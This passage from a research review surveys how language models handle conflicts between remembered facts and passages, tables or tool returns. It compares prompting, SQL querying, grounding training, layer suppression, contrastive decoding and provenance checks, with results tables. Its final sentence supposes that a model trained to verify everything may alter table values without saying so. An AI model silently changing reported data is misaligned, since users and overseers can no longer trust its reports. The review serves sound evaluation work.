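| OLMo2-13B | 25.9 / 16.0 / 4.8 | 57.5 / 31.6 / 50.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78.8 / 47.2 / 42.6 | 82.8 / 48.5 / 62.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 87.4 / 70.2 / 41.6 | 76.7 / 25.7 / 48.4 |

Conflict between the passage and the model's memory lowered accuracy for every model on both tasks, including GPT-5.2, the strongest model tested. When GPT-5.2 was told to ignore the passage and answer from memory, its accuracy was 89.2 percent with an agreeing passage, 71.8 percent with an implausible contradiction and 33.7 percent with a plausible one, so the text was still displacing its memory. When it was told to use only the passage, it strayed from the text more often if the passage was implausible, and its accuracy was about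 31 points lower than with an agreeing passage.

*Task Matters* calls GPT-5.2's 31-point gap the largest of any model, but its own figures show a gap of 45.8 points for Qwen2.5-14B. A side experiment that varied how forcefully the prompt was worded has a more serious inconsistency. In that experiment, Mistral-7B answered from the passage more accurately when a plausible passage contradicted it (57.5 percent with the neutral wording) than when the passage agreed with it (44.8 percent). This reverses the paper's main result, yet the paper concludes that the pattern held.

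The two tasks that call for both answers correspond to reporting the conflict, and here the open models did very badly. With a plausible contradiction, they gave exactly the two right options in 0 to 2.1 percent of cases when combining a passage with memory, and in 0.2 to 10.2 percent when they had two passages. The paper's headline measure for these tasks, the F1 score, hides this because it gives partial credit. A model that names one right option and omits the other has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, so

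F1 = 2 × 1 × 0.5 / (1 + 0.5) = 0.67

GPT-5.2 scored 59.7 with two plausible passages, which a model could reach while hardly ever reporting both answers.

Changes to the passage that helped on one task could hurt on another. Adding an explanation of why the passage's answer was right raised Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy from 70.2 to 85.5 percent when the task was to answer from the passage, but lowered it from 25.7 to 4.1 percent when the task was to answer from memory. Repeating the passage also made models more likely to give only the passage's answer when they should have given both that answer and the one they remembered.

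These results come from passages and multiple-choice questions, not from tables or tool calls. The target answer in the memory task is whatever the model believed, which may be false. The number of questions ranges from 177 for OLMo2-7B to 7,250 for GPT-5.2, so comparisons between models are rough.

### Two labelled answers

An older proposal avoids having to choose a source. In *DisentQA* (2022), Aharoni, Neeman and colleagues trained T5 to give two answers at once, one from the passage, labelled "contextual", and one from memory, labelled "parametric". They built the training examples by changing the passages that came with questions, such as which country borders both Belarus and Romania.

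| Passage | Contextual answer | Parametric answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original, about Ukraine | Ukraine | Ukraine |
| Edited, with Brazil in place of Ukraine | Brazil | Ukraine |
| Empty or unrelated | Unanswerable | Ukraine |

With edited passages, the largest model's contextual answer matched the edited value in 84.91 percent of cases, compared with 66.81 percent for a model trained only on original passages, though its accuracy on original passages was about a point lower. With unrelated passages, it correctly answered "unanswerable" 99.49 percent of the time. A version trained on the same examples but giving only one answer did equally well on the edited passages (84.98 percent), so the improvement came from the examples, not from giving a second answer.

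The parametric answers were less trustworthy. With edited passages, the two answers were identical in 18.46 percent of cases because one source had influenced the other. When a passage put Ben Savage in *Pirates of the Caribbean*, both answers were Johnny Depp. An answer from memory shouldn't depend on the passage, yet 44.69 percent of these answers were right with an edited passage and only 31.14 percent with an empty one. Aharoni and colleagues suggest that the model took hints from the edited text. On questions whose answers didn't appear in the training set, accuracy with an empty passage was 7.40 percent, so many of the "parametric" answers probably repeated answers from the recent training instead of drawing on older knowledge.

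An assistant could use the same format today, replying, for example, "Table: Madrid. Memory: Paris." This would help both the employee with the stale database and the user with the corrupted search result. It is less practical for calculations, because each value on which the sources differ doubles the number of possible results. The question about Mbappé's country and its capital has four possible answers when the tester edits both tables, and a calculation with ten disputed values could have 1,024. At some point the model has to pick one source and identify it in the answer.

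## What makes models follow the source more often

A developer who wants the assistant to report Madrid can reword the prompt, have the database work out the answer, train the model further, intervene in its internal processing, or check the reply before the employee sees it. Most of these methods come from research on passages, and many make a model more likely to follow the text whether or not it is true. This helps an employee who asks what the table lists, but it makes a false search result more harmful to someone who asks about the world.

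### Wording the request

In 2023, Zhou and colleagues reworded factual questions to ask for a speaker's opinion. Their prompt presents the passage as something Bob said and asks for the answer "in Bob's opinion". In the France example, Bob says that the capital of France is Madrid, and the model is asked what the capital is in Bob's opinion. They reason that people can answer a factual question from memory but have to listen to Bob to learn what he thinks. In one edited passage, Bosco replaces Lady Gaga as the star of a Super Bowl halftime show. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 answered Lady Gaga when asked the plain question and Bosco when asked for Bob's opinion.

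They also put up to 16 solved examples before the question. In the counterfactual examples, the passages contained false facts and the answers agreed with those facts. The table shows text-davinci-003's memorization ratio in percent.

| Question | No examples | True examples | Counterfactual examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 35.2 | 53.3 | 7.0 |
| Bob's opinion | 11.0 | 32.1 | 3.9 |
| Bob's opinion, with an instruction to read the text | 9.1 | 29.3 | 3.0 |

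True examples made the model rely more on memory. Zhou and colleagues suspect this is because a model can answer them without reading the passage, which it can't do with counterfactual examples.

The changes did little or no harm on unedited passages, where the right answer appeared in 92.1 percent of replies to the plain prompt and in 92.7 percent with all the changes combined. But Zhou and colleagues assume that the passage is reliable, so they didn't test passages that a model should reject.

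In a test of only 113 questions, the opinion question with an instruction raised text-davinci-003's rate of choosing "I don't know" from 30.6 to 87.8 percent when the passage didn't contain the answer, and the model still got every answerable question right. With three examples in the prompt, the same wording improved Llama-2-7B-chat, a smaller model, from 69.4 to 91.8 percent on the unanswerable questions but lowered its score from 56.5 to 43.5 percent on the answerable ones.

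*ParamMute* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested several remedies on LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, using real documents that correctly contradicted the model's closed-book answer. Averaged over six sets of questions, the opinion prompt with an instruction reduced the share of remembered answers from 10.9 to 7.9 percent, but it also reduced the share of answers that matched the document from 63.4 to 55.6 percent. The memorization ratio improved even though the model gave fewer right answers.

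On counterfactual passages, the same prompt raised the share of answers that followed the passage from 26.2 to 66.2 percent for ordinary questions, but only from 14.9 to 16.8 percent for questions that required several steps. A developer who tests a prompt on single-cell lookups may therefore overestimate how much it will help with joins.

Cheng and colleagues tried to resolve conflicts between tools and memory with opinion prompts, a warning about possible misinformation, and extra retrieved documents. They conclude that none of the three is effective. Opinion prompts, which ask the model what a speaker thinks, are a poor fit for their test. Most of the questions have a factually correct answer and the tool was often wrong, so a model could report the tool's claim accurately and still answer incorrectly.

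Instructions can also make a model more skeptical of a tool. Varlamov and colleagues warned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that the tool might be unreliable, and in another version asked it to judge which source was more likely to be correct. The model then kept its own right answer against a wrong tool more often, by 13 percentage points with the warning and 32 with the request to judge. It also followed the tool less often when the tool was correct, by 7 and 9 points. After an explicit tool error, it withheld an answer less often, by 61 and 54 points, and filled the gap from memory instead.

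Varlamov and colleagues tested these two instructions on four models, along with a third that allowed the model to abstain and report the conflict. The models kept right answers more often in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and instruction, but only three of the increases held up under all three wordings of the rest of the prompt.

The tool's provider can give the model information it lacks, such as how reliable a source is. Yang and colleagues added details about the source and its reliability to search results, which modestly reduced how often models adopted false answers. A plain "Low" or "High" reliability label worked somewhat better, and "Low" reduced adoption in every model they tested. Such a label would suit the database last updated in 2024, because its owner knows it is out of date, but it can't help with an error nobody has noticed.

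### Letting the database work out the answer

In the experiment described earlier, Kulkarni and colleagues had models write SQL queries without seeing the table's values, so the models couldn't replace those values while reading.

The table compares this method's accuracy, in percent, with that of two others in which the model reads the source table. In one, the model reasons step by step in writing, and in the other it writes a Python program. The gap is in percentage points. For the SQL rows, the prompt included example queries chosen to resemble the question.

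| Model and method | Original data | Edited data | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, written reasoning | 69.90 | 48.50 | 21.40 |
| GPT-4o, Python | 56.40 | 47.07 | 9.33 |
| GPT-4o, SQL | 71.63 | 68.67 | 2.96 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, written reasoning | 66.46 | 55.75 | 10.71 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, Python | 53.83 | 46.20 | 7.63 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, SQL | 65.29 | 65.13 | 0.16 |

SQL raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the edited data by 20 points over written reasoning. With Python, the model reads the table and copies the values it needs into its program, so it can still write a remembered value instead of the one in the table. Python narrowed the gap between accuracy on the original data and on the edited data, but only by lowering accuracy on the original data.

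SQL also helped with long tables. With written reasoning, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 74.15 percent on small tables to 56.13 percent on large ones. With SQL it fell only from 73.92 to 72.86 percent.

The method's main weakness is that a wrong query can return a believable answer. Kulkarni and colleagues found queries that returned one row when several were correct, ignored a condition such as "after 2015", or referred to columns that didn't exist. Only the GPT-4o results support their conclusion that SQL is strongest on the hardest questions. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 65.87 percent of the hard questions correctly with written reasoning and about 59 percent with SQL.

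A model's memory can also affect the query it writes. Suppose an employee asks which players are citizens of the country whose capital is Madrid. The edited country table lists Madrid as the capital of France, so the query should look up Madrid there and then find the French players. A model that remembers Madrid as Spain's capital might skip the lookup and search for Spanish players. The database would run that query correctly but return the wrong players.

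In an ordinary assistant, the model can also override a query's result when it writes the reply. Kulkarni and colleagues scored the result directly, so their test didn't include this step. A developer can prevent the override by having the application insert the result into a fixed sentence, such as "The table lists Madrid as the capital of France." The model can then add a warning in a separate field without changing the value.

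### Training with the source in view

Ordinary instruction tuning trains a model to produce a good answer to a question, often with no document to consult. *Context-Informed Grounding Supervision* (2025) argues that this encourages the model to rely on its memory. Its alternative places a relevant document before each answer in the training data and calculates the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, only on the answer:

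loss = −Σ log P(answer token | question, document, earlier answer tokens)

The sum leaves out the document's own tokens, so the training only pushes the model to produce the right answer when the document is there, and doesn't directly push it to memorize the document.

The study trained three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on about 29,000 examples. Average accuracy over 11 sets of questions was 3.8 to 6.3 points higher than with ordinary instruction tuning on the same amount of data. On a set designed to create conflicts with memory, accuracy was 11.6 to 21.0 points higher. The method did worse than ordinary tuning in 5 of the 33 comparisons, including a drop of 9.6 points for Llama 2 on one set.

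The trained models became worse at answering from memory. Without a document, they were about as accurate as ordinarily tuned models or less accurate. When the training loss also covered the document's tokens, the models recalled more but used documents less well. *Context-Informed Grounding Supervision* suggests switching between two versions of a model, depending on whether a document is available. For the company's assistant, weaker recall could also make errors harder to notice, because a model that can't recall Paris has no basis for flagging Madrid as a mistake.

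Models can also be trained with preference optimization, which uses pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. In Context-DPO, the preferred answer follows the text and the rejected one comes from memory. In the comparison by Huang and colleagues, this raised the share of answers that followed a counterfactual passage from 26.2 to 81.8 percent on ordinary questions, and from 14.9 to 58.9 percent on questions with several steps. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains only on good answers, did about as well, with 78.0 and 61.4 percent. On questions with several steps, both methods helped much more than the opinion prompt.

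These methods teach a model to prefer the text, whereas Varlamov and colleagues tried to teach it when to prefer the tool. In their training data, the preferred answer was the verified one when the tool was wrong, and the tool's value rather than a false alternative when the tool was right. The supervised version used only the preferred answers. They trained on one group of questions and tested on another, keeping related questions in the same group.

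They count a method as successful only if the model keeps its right answers more often and shows no statistically detectable drop in how often it follows correct returns. The table gives the rates in percent before training, after supervised fine-tuning and after preference optimization, in that order.

| Model | Kept its right answer against a wrong tool | Followed a right tool over its wrong answer | Withheld an answer after a tool error |
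|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 17.1 / 31.6 / 22.3 | 93.1 / 92.8 / 92.1 | 84.4 / 70.1 / 85.9 |
| gemma-2-9b-it | 9.2 / 26.9 / 18.6 | 86.3 / 91.8 / 86.5 | 99.5 / 97.9 / 98.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 6.5 / 3.3 / 6.3 | 91.8 / 97.7 / 91.2 | 80.6 / 77.7 / 79.3 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 10.9 / 53.4 / 16.4 | 86.0 / 57.9 / 81.5 | 73.9 / 16.2 / 70.2 |

Both kinds of training succeeded on Llama and Gemma and failed on Qwen and Mistral, so the model mattered more than the training method. Supervised fine-tuning made Qwen follow the tool more often whether the tool was right or wrong.

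Supervised training gave Mistral by far the largest gain in the first column. But the trained model also followed correct returns much less often, and after a tool error it nearly always gave an answer when it should have withheld one. Varlamov and colleagues conclude that it had learned to use tools less rather than to judge them better. In a test that used only false returns, its training would look like the best result of all.

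Even the successes were limited. Only Gemma's supervised training met the criterion under each of the three prompt wordings separately. On questions from other data sets, preference optimization raised the share of right answers that Gemma kept from 66.9 to 78.1 percent when the prompt stated the false value directly, but only from 31.4 to 36.1 percent when the value was in a passage. The same training lowered Gemma's rate of abstaining on unanswerable questions from 28.2 to 20.6 percent.

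### Turning down the layers that recall facts

Feed-forward layers seem to hold much of what a model remembers, so weakening them might make it rely more on the text. To choose the layers, Huang and colleagues measured the share of neurons that were active in each one:

activation ratio = active neurons in the layer / all neurons in the layer

They compared this ratio for answers that contradicted a document and answers that agreed with it. The difference was largest in a narrow band of layers from the middle of the model onward. They selected the eight layers with the largest differences and multiplied their outputs by a factor λ:

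new vector = old vector + attention output + λ × feed-forward output

With λ = 1 the model is unchanged, and with λ = 0, the setting they chose, the selected layers add nothing. They then trained the model to use documents. One part of the loss was

max(0, γ − log P(answer | question, document) + log P(answer | question))

This penalty disappears once the document makes the right answer more likely by at least the amount γ sets. Training can reach that threshold by making the answer more likely with the document or less likely without it.

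The table compares the average results on the six sets of real documents, in percent.

| Method | Gave the document's answer | Gave the remembered answer |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 63.4 | 10.9 |
| Ordinary supervised fine-tuning | 67.8 | 6.8 |
| Context-DPO | 65.6 | 7.0 |
| Suppressed layers only | 68.6 | 6.3 |
| Huang and colleagues' training only | 69.5 | 7.0 |
| Suppressed layers and training | 69.5 | 6.2 |

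Suppression and training each brought most of the benefit alone, and combining them added little. Averaged over three kinds of question about counterfactual passages, the combined method followed the text 54.6 points more often than the unmodified model, while ordinary fine-tuning gained 51.9 points.

The selected layers evidently do more than recall facts, because the share of answers that matched the document dropped sharply when Huang and colleagues suppressed ten layers instead of eight. The full method also made the right answer extremely unlikely when the model had no document. That is acceptable for an assistant that only reports from tables, but not for one that also has to notice when a table is wrong.

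Changing a model's internal processing might also make it less likely to repeat false tool returns. Varlamov and colleagues found that, in two of four model families, the right remembered answer was still among the leading internal candidates when the model repeated the tool's wrong one, so an intervention could in principle recover it. Yang and colleagues tried activation steering, which shifts a model's internal vectors in a chosen direction as it writes. Steering reduced how often models adopted false returns and improved accuracy in some models, but a poorly chosen strength lowered performance.

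### Comparing the scores with and without the source

Contrastive decoding leaves the model unchanged and alters how it picks the next token. Zhao, Monti and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Contextual Understanding in Large Language Models through Contrastive Decoding*, run the model on three inputs: the question alone, the question with a relevant document, and the question with an irrelevant one. They combine the resulting token scores z, z⁺ and z⁻:

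next-token probabilities = softmax(z + α(z⁺ − z⁻))

Softmax turns scores into probabilities, and α sets the size of the correction. A token gains if the relevant document supports it more than the irrelevant one does. Here are some invented scores for the France example, with α = 1:

| Input | Paris | Madrid |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 8 | 2 |
| With France's row | 7 | 6 |
| With an irrelevant row | 8.5 | 1 |
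| Combined | 8 + 7 − 8.5 = 6.5 | 2 + 6 − 1 = 7 |

Given France's row in the ordinary way, the model would answer Paris, which scores 7 to Madrid's 6. The combined scores favor Madrid because the irrelevant row raised Paris's score and lowered Madrid's. If it had changed neither score, the combined scores would equal those with France's row, and the answer would still be Paris.

Zhao and colleagues also let α vary from token to token. If the model is more confident without the document than with it, α is 1 minus its confidence without the document. Otherwise, α is its confidence with the document. For a well-memorized fact such as the capital of France, the model's confidence might be 0.99 without the table row and 0.8 with it. α is then 0.01, and the answer comes almost entirely from memory. Because this version favors whichever source gives higher confidence, it would often fail a test like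 ContraTable.

An older method, context-aware decoding, contrasts only the model's scores with and without the relevant document. In Zhao and colleagues' tests with real documents, models answered fewer questions correctly with this method than with ordinary reading in all 15 combinations of model and question set. Llama 2 70B answered 79.7 percent of the TriviaQA questions correctly from memory, 76.1 percent with ordinary reading, and 31.4 percent with context-aware decoding. A likely reason is that the contrast lowers the score of a right answer that both memory and the document support.

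The new method did better, scoring 78.4 percent with a fixed α and 81.7 percent with a varying one. Whether a fixed or varying α worked better depended on the model and question set, and Zhao and colleagues use whichever version scored higher when they discuss their method. The developer needs access to the token scores and has to compute three sets of them for every token.

### Checking the reply against the returned data

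After the model writes its reply, a program can compare each value in it with the saved tool return. If the return contains Madrid and the reply gives Paris instead, the program can block the reply, ask for a new one or replace the value.

The comparison has to use the right cell. In the rotated table, Paris is still in Germany's row, so a program that searches the whole table would accept it for France. The program must also recognize different ways of writing the same number and allow for values the model calculated. It should also accept a reply that gives Madrid as the table's value and adds a warning.

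*VeriGraph* (Jin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) builds these links into an agent that analyzes data files by writing code. As the code runs, the system records which variables each result depends on. The agent then attaches a claim to a variable and can derive further claims from earlier ones. A reader can trace each claim in the final answer back to the original files. For a claim that revenue grew by 12.3 percent, for example, the reader can find the calculation and the sales records behind it.

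The agent can attach a sentence only to a variable that exists, so it can't invent a source. But it could still attach "The capital of France is Paris" to a variable that contains Madrid. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the check "enforces provenance, not semantic truth". The link still shows an auditor which variable to check.

The paper measured how well the evidence supports an answer by splitting the answer into single claims and counting the share that the agent's record supported. Its 8-billion-parameter model reached 87.6 percent, so about one claim in eight still lacked support. Ordinary agents that alternate between reasoning and code reached 78.5 percent with GPT-5.4 and 59.5 percent with Qwen3-8B. The extra record-keeping didn't reduce the model's overall accuracy, which was 73.7 percent, compared with 73.2 percent for the next best system, Claude 4.5 Opus.

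This kind of check only compares the reply with the source. If a search result wrongly names Albert II instead of Laika, the check will pass a reply that repeats the error and may fail one that corrects it.

### Testing with true and false returns

Yang and colleagues also measured accuracy when the tools returned correct results, because a remedy can lower the adoption rate simply by making a model ignore its tools. Telling the model to verify the tool's output gave the best balance of the interventions they tried, since it reduced adoption for all three tools and largely preserved accuracy on correct results. The additional training methods they tested achieved little.

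Accuracy with correct tool results is a stronger check for some tools than for others. The models answered 54.7 percent of the search questions correctly without a tool, so ignoring the search results would have lowered their scores considerably. But they could solve most of the arithmetic problems unaided, so a model could ignore the code executor and still do well. To detect this, a tester should look at the problems that the model gets wrong without the tool, as Varlamov and colleagues do.

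Whether a remedy helps overall depends on how often each source is right. Take only the conflicts in which one source is right and the other is wrong, and let w be the share in which memory is right. Suppose that a remedy makes the model keep right answers g points more often and follow correct returns c points less often. Then

change in accuracy = w × g − (1 − w) × c

This is positive only if w is greater than c / (g + c). The table applies the formula to Varlamov and colleagues' results.

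| Remedy | Gain g | Cost c | Memory must be right in more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, warning about the tool | 13 | 7 | 35% of conflicts |
| Llama, instruction to judge the sources | 32 | 9 | 22% |
| Mistral, supervised fine-tuning | 41.8 | 27.6 | 40% |
| Mistral, preference optimization | 6.0 | 4.5 | 43% |

In the earlier example, the tool is right 95 percent of the time and memory 80 percent, so memory is right in only 17 percent of such conflicts and all four remedies would lower accuracy. If memory is right 99 percent of the time, as it might be for capitals, that share rises to 84 percent and all four would raise accuracy, provided that g and c stay the same for such well-known facts. A remedy that raises accuracy on a test full of capitals could therefore lower it on a table of customers and suppliers.

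Researchers should also test any remedy by editing values in a table and asking the model what the table lists, because a model that has learned to verify everything may start to correct the table without saying so.
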